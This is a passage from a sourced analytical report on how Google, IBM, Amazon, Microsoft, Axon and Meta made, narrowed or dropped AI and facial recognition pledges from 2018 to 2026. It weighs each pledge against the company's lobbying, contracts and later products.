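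The decision has some value as a signal. Google had no such service on the market, so it gave up only possible sales, and nobody outside the company knows how large those would have been. But it held back without waiting for a law, while Amazon and Microsoft were selling. That weakens any claim that a large company cannot afford to abstain alone. It doesn't refute Brad Smith's point about governments, which could still buy from other companies and did.

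### What Pichai asked for in 2020

In January 2020 Pichai published an article in the Financial Times, *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (Pichai, 2020). "There's no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated," he wrote. He argued that companies could not just build new technology and let market forces decide how people would use it.

The article was much less definite about what the rules should be. Pichai suggested that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, could serve as a foundation, TechCentral reported. He said existing medical rules would be a good starting point for devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, and that self-driving cars would need "appropriate new rules that consider all relevant costs and benefits", according to TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation*. Few people would object to that last standard, and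 Smith's December 2018 list had been far more specific.

Google's 2020 call for AI rules was close to its earlier position. In a 34-page paper on AI governance published a year earlier, Google favoured limited legislation and asked governments to help with five subjects, including safety and liability (Biometric Update, *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*). A sceptical report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) described embracing regulation as the latest trend among Silicon Valley executives, "as long as the rules are written on their terms".

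Pichai came closest to a concrete position in Brussels, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, was considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places. Biometric Update's *Google CEO backs facial biometrics moratorium and calls for AI regulation* reports that he said regulation "can be immediate but maybe there's a waiting period", and that the decision was up to governments. His words were more tentative than the headline suggests. Smith, by contrast, compared the proposed ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do.

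Each man's view matched his company's sales. A ban would have cost Google's cloud business almost nothing, because Google had no such service to withdraw, and would have stopped its competitors from selling theirs for the banned use. This doesn't make Pichai insincere, since Google had chosen not to sell such a service more than a year before. But a company that thought the technology dangerous could have asked outright for a law on it. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is 'no question'* (2020) asked why he had not done so, and criticized him with a line from his own article, "principles that remain on paper are meaningless".

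### What Google told the Commission

The European Commission had asked for comments on a plan to regulate "high-risk" AI in sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy. Google sent a 45-page response in May 2020. It urged the EU to rely on current laws and to fill any gaps with "practical, principles-based rules", as Foo (2020) reported for Reuters. It also wanted liability law left as it was and warned against mandatory requirements on training data.

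Google complained that the Commission had defined AI so loosely that its rules might cover "all contemporary software", according to Rappler. The complaint was reasonable, because a definition that included spreadsheet macros would waste regulators' and companies' time.

In *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, Google recommended that existing review bodies, such as those for medical devices, also check risky AI products before sale. It expected that high-risk uses outside those bodies' reach would "(probably)" be rare. For those uses, it proposed that governments publish guidance and that companies assess their own products and document the risks, perhaps with further scrutiny after launch.

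None of this contradicts Pichai's article, which also started from existing law. But together the two documents contained few proposals that would have placed new obligations on Google.

The filing doesn't look much like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Google argued that wider liability would "disproportionately hinder European SMEs" (small and medium-sized businesses). A dominant firm that wanted to burden small competitors would have kept quiet about that or supported the change. Large companies often invoke small ones when they lobby, so this may not have been Google's real concern, but the argument suggests that Google wanted few new rules rather than rules that would keep competitors out.

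In its summary of the filing, Google also mentioned that its principles ruled out AI for mass surveillance, but it did not ask the Commission to make that a rule for everybody. EU legislation would probably not have covered weapons, because defence belongs mainly to the member states, but surveillance was well within the scope of the debate. A company that had already given up such work had little to lose from a law that would also have bound its competitors.

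Google's later paper *Recommendations for Regulating AI* conceded that self-regulation "is not enough". It proposed that the organisation using an AI system, not the supplier of a multipurpose component, should carry out the risk assessment, because suppliers "cannot verify the end-uses" of their systems. This is often true of software sold to thousands of customers, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 principles, in which Google promised to evaluate the likely uses of its technology. If Google could not find out how customers used its products, it could not be sure of keeping its promises on surveillance. Google later lobbied over the EU's AI Act, which grew out of this consultation.

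### The pledges disappear

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles, removing all four items in the section on applications it would not pursue, including the promises on weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) shows that the section was still online on 30 January.

Google replaced them with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with what users want, its responsibilities to society, and international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). The revision thus kept international law and human rights, but as something to align with. A reader could check a contract against the old text because it named things Google would not build, whereas it is hard to say what contract would breach a promise of appropriate oversight.

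James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since Google introduced the principles in 2018. They also argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

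Few people outside the industry knowingly used AI in 2018, but hundreds of millions did by 2025. No company can foresee seven years of such change, and rewriting a promise in public is more honest than quietly breaking it. If Google's leaders had come to believe that democratic governments needed the company's help to defend themselves, they had an honest reason to drop the weapons pledge, which limited the help it could give.

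However, the argument covers only part of what Google removed. More capable AI makes a promise about weapons more important, and is not in itself a reason to drop one. The point about democracies is a better reason, but it could have supported a narrower change, such as an exception for defensive systems sold to elected governments. It gives no reason to drop the promise on surveillance, since a democracy can presumably lead in AI without violating internationally accepted norms. Google seems to agree, since its *Our approach to facial recognition*, still online in July 2026, states that face recognition should not be used in surveillance that violates those norms.

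The government had also changed. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political or commercial motive but doesn't prove one. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, called the revision a broken promise and traced the original principles to Maven.

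### Military work and resignations, to December 2026

Google did military work before 2025. While the 2018 pledges still stood, it took on Project Nimbus, which supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to leading weapons manufacturers, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Critics saw this as a breach of the pledges. Google could respond by citing its own distinction between general-purpose tools and custom work, which shows how much the 2018 text allowed.

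In April 2026 Google announced a contract to supply AI for classified Pentagon work. On 1 May the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, named Google among eight companies with agreements covering its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google might have been able to sign under its 2018 principles too, since they permitted a good deal of military work. But it would then have had to explain publicly why the contract did not involve weapons or unlawful surveillance, which it has not had to do since the February 2025 revision.

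Some employees tried to restore limits. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drafted red lines and oversight terms for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner complains that the proposal went unevaluated and that Google then "quietly" signed. This is one side of a dispute. Turner also anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused such terms. That objection is plausible, since the Pentagon was then in open conflict with Anthropic over limits on military use.

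A Google director also resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. The BBC spoke to several workers who had left or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). About two months after the employees' letter in 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. The 2026 Pentagon agreement was still in place in late October, six months after Google announced it.

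The 2018 principles had some value. They lasted six years and eight months, and the facial recognition decision that Google based on them is still in force. Because they were in writing, reporters could date their removal to within a few days, and critics could identify what Google had removed. But employees and critics could only cite the text, and no customer, court or regulator could hold Google to it. Executives who wanted a different strategy were free to rewrite it, as Anthropic's executives did with their company's safety policy in 2026.

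According to a heading in Turner's account, Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". He may have meant the general aim of weighing benefits against harms, which is in both versions. But the 2025 version no longer includes the list of things Google would not build, which was the part the Maven protesters had asked for.

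## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to police, 2020 to 2026

Google had held back its facial recognition service, but IBM, Amazon and Microsoft already had such products when they made promises of their own within four days in June 2020. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May, and protests against police violence had spread across the United States. Police could use facial recognition to identify people at a protest, and it tended to make more mistakes on darker skin, though it played no role in Floyd's death, as Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias* pointed out.

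### Three announcements in four days

IBM was the first of the three companies to act, on Monday 8 June 2020. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress who had just introduced a police reform bill. In the letter, reproduced in the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he stated that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), the company would no longer market, sell or update these products, but would support existing clients as needed.

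On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the facial recognition technology in Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images and video. Amazon said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

At an online Washington Post event in 2020, Microsoft's Brad Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). VentureBeat reported that a spokesperson confirmed the statement but gave no further details.

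| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Facial recognition in Rekognition | Facial recognition technology |
| Customers covered | All | Police, with no country named | Police departments in the United States |
| Exceptions | Support for existing clients | Organisations that help trafficking victims and missing children, three of them named | None stated |
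| Duration | No end date | One year | Until Congress passes a suitable law |
| Law named as the condition | None | None, though Amazon hoped for "appropriate rules" | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM announced a market exit, while Amazon and Microsoft announced moratoriums. The headline on Vanian's article described all three companies as "barring police" from using the technology, and most people probably understood the announcements that way. The companies' wording was narrower. "General purpose" left IBM free to build a face-matching system for a particular customer. Amazon didn't say whether "police" included the FBI or immigration officers. Smith's phrase, "police departments in the United States", excludes foreign police and, on a natural reading, federal agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, to which Microsoft had pitched facial recognition in 2017 and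 2018.

Smith's demand for a national law was strict enough to rule out sales even to police in Washington State, who would soon be working under a law on government use of facial recognition that Microsoft had helped to bring about. The state had enacted that law, SB 6280, ten weeks earlier, and Smith had called it a breakthrough. But he left it to Microsoft to decide whether a future law was sufficiently grounded in human rights.

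Smith also repeated his 2018 argument. He said that if every responsible company left the market to others "not prepared to take a stand", this would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens, and that Congress had to act too (Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police* has the longer quotation). He was right about the market, because most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, as The Independent noted a year later. The three companies therefore could not have ended police use on their own.

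### How much the promises cost

None of the companies published a figure for lost sales, and what is known suggests that the sums were small.

Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020) cited a CNBC report that facial recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue. Verdict argued that the business had never been particularly profitable and that IBM could not match its rivals' collections of images. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 test that also embarrassed Microsoft, found that IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35 percent on darker-skinned women. A company that gives up a weak product can look principled without losing much. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, told Consumer Reports that people could fairly question how much IBM was sacrificing, but that the exit would still put pressure on others.

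The protests probably affected the timing of IBM's announcement more than the decision to leave. The company told Axios that it had made the decision over months and had already informed customers. A person familiar with the matter attributed the decision to more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates, according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020).

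Microsoft gave up no current police revenue. *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported Smith's statement that the company did not supply facial recognition to any US police department. He attributed this to principles the company already had, so the pledge turned an existing practice into a public promise. The promise has some value because reporters can hold a company to it more easily than to an unannounced practice, but an insincere company with no police customers could have made it just as easily.

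Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition from June 2016 until the pause, according to GeekWire. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the office paid about $700 to load its photographs and then about $7 a month for searches. Even a thousand customers paying $7 a month would have brought in only $84,000 a year, while Amazon's cloud division took in about $45 billion in 2020. Amazon may have hoped for much larger contracts later, and it risked annoying police forces that bought its other services, but outsiders can't measure either loss.

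Amazon had also been under pressure from the ACLU, which had campaigned against its sales to police for two years, and from shareholders, who had voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance at the annual meeting on 27 May, two weeks before the pause. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes a policy analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, who credited the pause to years of work by civil society groups and investors.

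Amazon had been asking for rules for sixteen months when Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future called its pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its algorithms and then send lobbyists to push for "industry-friendly" rules, as Fortune (2020) reported.

### What Amazon asked for and what it lobbied for

Michael Punke, who ran public policy for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, published five guidelines for legislators in February 2019. They appear in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*:

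- Anyone who uses facial recognition must obey existing law, including civil rights law.
- Police officers should review a match themselves before deciding to interview or detain someone, and should not act on the match alone.
- Police should use a confidence threshold of 99 percent when they try to identify people.
- Police should describe their use of the technology in regular transparency reports.
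- Public and commercial premises should display notices where cameras and facial recognition are in use together.

Punke supported "an appropriate national legislative framework" and offered the guidelines for lawmakers to draw on. They were specific enough to write into law, and the human review rule would have given suspects some protection. But they placed nearly all the duties on Amazon's customers. Smith's list, published two months earlier, would have required vendors to allow independent testing and police to get a court order before tracking named people in public. Punke only encouraged voluntary testing standards and did not mention court orders. He also wrote that new technology "should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse", which ruled out the moratoriums the ACLU wanted.

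Customers could ignore the 99 percent threshold, which was only a recommendation. Biometric Update reported in October 2019 that one of the few US police forces known to use Rekognition had admitted that it did not follow Amazon's guidance. Punke said that in more than two years Amazon had not received "a single report of misuse by law enforcement". This is weak evidence of good conduct, because people whom the police identify with facial recognition may never find out. AWS's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the PBS programme *Frontline* in early 2020 that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used the technology.

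Jassy had welcomed federal legislation at a conference in Arizona in June 2019, saying that police and companies alike had to be "accountable" for their actions (Hellmann, *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology*, 2019). In September Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told reporters that the public policy team was "actually working on facial recognition regulations". Engadget took this to mean that the company was drafting laws for Congress to adopt (*Amazon wants to write the rules regulating facial recognition tech*, 2019). Bezos openly acknowledged the commercial advantage, saying that the stability of having standards would probably be "healthy for the whole industry" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon announces facial recognition support after own technology faces privacy concerns*, 2019). Amazon does not appear to have published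 a draft bill.

While Amazon was asking Congress for a national law, it worked against stricter local rules in Portland, Oregon, where the city council was preparing a ban that would cover private businesses as well as city agencies. Amazon submitted no public testimony, but GeekWire found in public records that it had spent $24,000 lobbying council staff, starting in December 2019. Jo Ann Hardesty, a commissioner who led the campaign for the ban, said the company hoped to stop it or at least soften its language. The council passed the ban in September 2020, three months into Amazon's pause.

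*How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), a Reuters investigation based partly on internal documents, reported that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Before Washington State passed a law on biometric data, such as face scans and voice recordings, in 2017, Amazon won so many exemptions that it expected the law to have "little, if any" effect on its practices, according to an internal document. In Virginia, Amazon increased its political donations tenfold over four years and drafted the privacy bill that the state enacted in 2021.

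The Washington lobbying came before Amazon's public calls for regulation, so it doesn't contradict them. The Virginia lobbying is harder to excuse. Virginia's law requires consent before a company processes biometric data, but its definition of that data leaves out photographs, video and "data generated therefrom", which arguably excludes the face templates that matter most. Only the attorney general can enforce the law; individuals cannot sue. Amazon replied that the premise of the Reuters story was flawed and that the reporters had relied on early, incomplete drafts.

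Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, accused Amazon of blocking privacy legislation while "claiming to support" it, Lincoln Daily News reported. Most of the bills that Reuters examined were about consumer data in general, and a company can want rules for police use of facial recognition without wanting rules for smart speakers. Still, Amazon had publicly asked for regulation in broad terms while privately working for exemptions. Greer's prediction about lobbyists was largely correct, although Amazon was already doing what it described.

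### Congress passes no law

The Justice in Policing Act, which the recipients of Krishna's letter had introduced on the day he wrote, came closest to passing. According to Consumer Reports, one provision would have required police to get a warrant before running facial recognition on body camera footage. The House passed the bill in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but it stalled in the Senate both times. Other Democrats introduced a moratorium on federal use of the technology in June 2020 and reintroduced it in later sessions, but it never passed. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law on facial recognition.

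IBM lobbied openly for the policing bill. Its head of government affairs wrote to Congress urging members to pass it (Padilla, 2021). The letter gave four reasons, such as making it easier to sue officers and to investigate misconduct. None of them concerned facial recognition. IBM had taken a political risk on police reform, but the letter is weak evidence of how far it wanted rules for its own industry.

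Without a federal law, Microsoft's moratorium continued by default. Amazon had to make a decision, because its year was about to run out.

### Amazon's pause and its limits

In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice". It gave no reason, and activists had been asking it that month to make the ban permanent, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension and asked governments to end all police use of face recognition.

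The extension suggests that Amazon was not just waiting for the protests to pass, since it could have let the pause expire on 10 June 2021 and blamed Congress for doing nothing. But "until further notice" is a weaker commitment than Microsoft's condition, because Amazon can end the pause whenever it chooses.

Later reporting made it clearer how little the pause covered. In January 2024 FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition in its inventory of AI uses. The project, called Tyr, was in its initiation phase. The FBI planned to adapt Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information".

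Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium. It said the moratorium applied to police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations, and that the service could do many other things. That is a fair answer based on what the inventory describes, since finding a gun in a photograph doesn't require identifying anyone in it. The phrase about identifying information leaves some doubt, but the entry doesn't establish that the FBI compared faces.

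But the answer was narrower than the original announcement, which had referred to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" without mentioning criminal investigations or a particular feature. The narrower version is in AWS's terms of service, which also exempt the use of face comparison to identify or find missing people. The 2020 statement had mentioned only outside organisations such as Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and did not make clear that police departments could still run some face searches.

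#### The Israeli photographs

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, reported that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. Rolling Stone keeps large databases on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It told Amazon it intended to use Rekognition for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Soldiers routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints after the ground invasion of October 2023.

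The Israeli military reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Its use to identify hostages was already public, since Biometric Update had reported in 2023 that Israeli volunteers used Rekognition to look for missing and dead people after the Hamas attack of 7 October and then handed the work to the military.

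AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and that it does not discuss customers without their consent. It also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices and described their visits as routine customer meetings. The Israeli military told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss its operational contracts.

The documents leave gaps. Writing for HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel, Truzman (2026) objected in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* that the Guardian had not established whether soldiers treated a Rekognition result as a lead to check or as sufficient grounds to detain someone. He added that the wrongful identifications the Guardian mentioned, which the New York Times had reported in 2024, involved software from an Israeli company, Corsight, and not Rekognition.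 Both points are sound, but they concern the harm that the system did, and neither disproves the reported upload or its purpose.

None of this breaches the moratorium as Amazon worded it, because it covers police and not armies. But people who thought the 2020 announcement meant Amazon would keep face matching away from armed officials would reasonably feel misled. Comparing a stranger's face with a government database of suspects is off limits to a detective in Oregon but was apparently open to soldiers at a checkpoint in Gaza, where a wrong match could have worse consequences.

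The claim of no visibility may well be true of customers' data, which customers generally don't want a cloud company to inspect. But if Rolling Stone told Amazon about its plan, as the Guardian reported, Amazon knew the purpose without inspecting anything. It could have refused, or made its 2019 guidelines on human review and the 99 percent threshold a condition of use. Whether it did either is unknown.

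#### Ring

Amazon also owns Ring, which makes doorbells and security cameras. When Amazon extended its pause in 2021, CE Pro's *Amazon Extends Ban on Sharing Face Recognition with Police* (2021) told installers that Ring devices did not use Amazon's face recognition technology. That changed in December 2025, when Ring introduced Familiar Faces in the United States. A camera's owner can name up to 50 people, and the system then announces who is at the door.

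Ring leaves facial recognition off until the owner turns it on. Amazon has said it encrypts the face data, does not share it and deletes unnamed faces after 30 days. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that neighbours, delivery drivers and passing children cannot opt out of being scanned by somebody else's doorbell. People have made the same complaint about Google's Nest cameras.

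Familiar Faces is for households, so Amazon's moratorium on police use does not cover it. But the feature conflicts with the idea, common in 2020, that Amazon had backed away from facial recognition. Ring did not offer the feature at launch in Illinois, Texas or Portland, all of which have laws on biometric data or facial recognition. Amazon had lobbied against Portland's ban, which protected passers-by there from the feature.

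### IBM and the British Home Office

In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to build a national biometrics platform. The first stage was fingerprint matching. Later stages would add face matching for immigration officials and then for the police. IBM's exit had looked like the most complete of the three because it applied to every customer.

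IBM argued that this did not break its promise. A spokesperson said the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and still opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The Home Office platform would compare suspects with stored fingerprints and photographs. It could not accept video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd.

IBM has a case on the wording, because a platform built for one ministry is not general-purpose software. In his letter, Krishna had asked for a national debate on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, but he had not promised that IBM would never supply it.

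But IBM had undermined this defence itself. In September 2020 it asked the US Commerce Department to restrict exports of systems that compare one face with many, which it described as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The Home Office platform was to do this kind of matching. IBM was asking for a rule that would cost it very little, since it had just left the market and its competitors had not.

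IBM said in 2020 that it was leaving facial recognition, but in 2023 it agreed to build a police face-matching system. The contract was worth £54.7 million, far more than anything IBM is known to have given up. Only part of that is revenue from facial recognition, because the contract also covers fingerprints and other services, but the business IBM closed had no significant revenue, according to CNBC's sources.

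### Microsoft's restrictions of 2022 and 2024

Microsoft wrote its spoken pledge into the rules for its products. The documentation for Azure Face, its cloud facial recognition service, bars US police departments from using the recognition features and bars other customers from letting them do so. This improves on Smith's 2020 pledge, because a ban on sales alone would have allowed another company to build a police product using Microsoft's service.

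In June 2022 Microsoft extended its limits on facial recognition to all customers. New customers had to apply for access and describe their intended use, and existing customers had a year to get approval or lose the service. Microsoft also withdrew features meant to infer a person's emotions, sex, age and similar traits from a photograph. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI and had testified for it on Washington State's moratorium bill in 2019, explained that scientists did not agree on what emotions are or whether a face reveals them.

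These restrictions are better evidence of sincerity than the police pledge, because Microsoft took features away from customers who already used them, and no law required it to. But it has not published the cost, which may have been modest, and it kept some of the features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The retired features also included guessing sex from a face, the function on which *Gender Shades* had embarrassed the company.

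In May 2024, Microsoft added a further restriction to the terms for Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The new terms at first appeared to ban US police departments from using the service at all. Microsoft then told TechCrunch that the text contained an error and that the ban applied only to facial recognition. The corrected terms also banned police worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

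The correction left police free to use the service for writing reports or summarising recordings, which is probably a bigger market. Even so, the rule on mobile cameras covered foreign police, whom Smith's pledge had left out, and banned a use of AI models that hardly existed when he made the pledge. Microsoft's pledge has held up better than Amazon's or IBM's, partly because Smith promised something narrow and Microsoft then added to it. Federal agencies remain the main gap. Neither Smith's words nor the Azure Face rule on police departments clearly covers the Drug Enforcement Administration, the only police customer Microsoft is known to have pursued.

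## Meta and Axon bring face recognition back, and police use continues, 2019 to 2026

Axon, which sells cameras to police, held back face recognition in June 2019, a year before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their pledges. Meta shut down Facebook's system in November 2021. Both companies have since gone back to the technology, and police forces never stopped using it.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an Arizona company that also makes the Taser, dominates the American market for police body cameras. In 2018 it appointed an outside board to advise it on the ethics of its AI products, though it was free to ignore the advice. That April, civil rights campaigners urged the board to declare live face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical, in a letter posted by EFF (2018), a digital rights nonprofit. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined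 to join the board. Its eleven members included lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Axon offered each of them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) advised against face recognition on body cameras. The board considered the accuracy figures sellers liked to quote, such as 99 percent, meaningless without details of lighting, distance and movement. It understood that the software performed quite poorly on body cameras, both matching the wrong person (a false positive) and missing the right one (a false negative). False positives worried the board more in enforcement, because an officer expecting trouble might approach an innocent person. The software also did worse on people of colour, women and the young. Because American policing was already unequal, the board called deployment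 with such gaps a "complete non-starter".

More accurate software would not have satisfied the board by itself. Its members feared that police would buy a tool for one purpose and use it for another, and they wanted Axon to build in limits. They also wanted evidence of a benefit. One proposed use was identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, but the members did not know how often that happened. They left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified. The board called on governments to regulate it, but Axon did not do so in its own name.

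The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said only that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" and that its researchers would keep studying the technology. He gave no date or condition for ending the pause, so Axon could decide when to end it. Like Google, the company gave up possible sales, not existing ones. But "agencies wanted it", as Smith recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), and Axon was well placed to sell them the technology.

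Nine of the board's twelve members resigned in 2022 over a different product, drones armed with Tasers. That spring, the board had voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of them. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station the drones in schools and public places, with live surveillance cameras around them. The resigning members complained in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its promise to consult them, but they also credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products.

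Axon halted the drone plan, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The ethics board resignations mattered for face recognition because Axon lost most of the outsiders who could have judged whether the technology was ready.

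### The Edmonton trial

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Alberta, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers wore the cameras on ordinary shifts. The software ran whenever a camera was actively recording, but it did not alert the officers, and trained staff checked possible matches later. The police planned to delete the still images used for matching and keep the video under their normal rules.

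The watch list contained 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald.

Because the software compares each face with every entry on that list, a longer list produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, a passer-by who is not on the list would have about a 0.7 percent chance of a false match against the 7,065 entries. Edmonton has slightly more than a million residents, so roughly 0.7 percent of them are on the list. If officers met residents at random, about half of all matches would be wrong, even if the software never missed a listed person. The real share of wrong matches could be lower because police meet listed people more often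 than chance, but the error rate on a moving camera could also be much worse than one in a million.

Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a launch. He argued that the software had become significantly more accurate, that police elsewhere already used it, and that testing outside the United States would help Axon work out the safeguards. Axon would tune the system to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing some people on the list, and a human would review every match. These measures address part of what the board had said about false positives. A silent trial is a sensible way to measure errors, since no officer can act on a wrong match.

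But the board had wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups before it would reconsider. Axon conceded to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", so it had probably not met the requirement of equal performance. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said that Axon should disclose its evaluations and that neither police nor vendors should make this decision alone.

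Axon would not say whose software it was using. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later identified the supplier as Corsight, an Israeli company whose software was involved in wrongful identifications in Gaza. Essex Police in England had paused its use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias, although the company holds a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution.

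The office of Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The police said they only had to submit the assessment, but McLeod said they needed her approval to go ahead and that the law made no exception for pilots, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the trial was probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

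A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January. In April 2026 the chair of the city's police commission was still expecting a report. Neither Axon nor the police appear to have published any results since.

Axon can't easily blame its competitors for its return to face recognition. Motorola Solutions, its closest rival, told the Associated Press that it could add facial recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification. Axon has a growing business in Canada, and *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) reports that it has lobbied the federal government and four provinces there. That lobbying was for body cameras in general, so it is weak evidence about why Axon resumed face recognition.

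### Facebook deletes a billion templates

Facebook used face recognition for about a decade to identify people in its users' photographs. On 2 November 2021 its parent company, newly renamed Meta, said it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, according to PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021). Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president for AI, cited concerns in society and wrote that regulators were "still in the process of providing a clear set of rules". SiliconANGLE's *Following growing concern, Meta will shut down its face recognition system* (2021) quotes him as favouring "a narrow set of use cases" in the meantime.

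Illinois already had a clear rule. Its 2008 law on biometric data requires a company to get consent before it collects a face scan. Facebook users had brought a class action under that law, which The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition, will delete templates* mentions as background to the shutdown. The company had settled the case for $650 million earlier in 2021. Texas sued in 2022 over the collection of its residents' biometric data, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024). Pesenti was right that no national law existed, but the lawsuits gave Meta a strong reason to stop regardless of what Congress did. Bernoff, in *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here's why I don't trust it*, suspected another motive, because leaked internal documents were damaging the company's reputation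 at the time.

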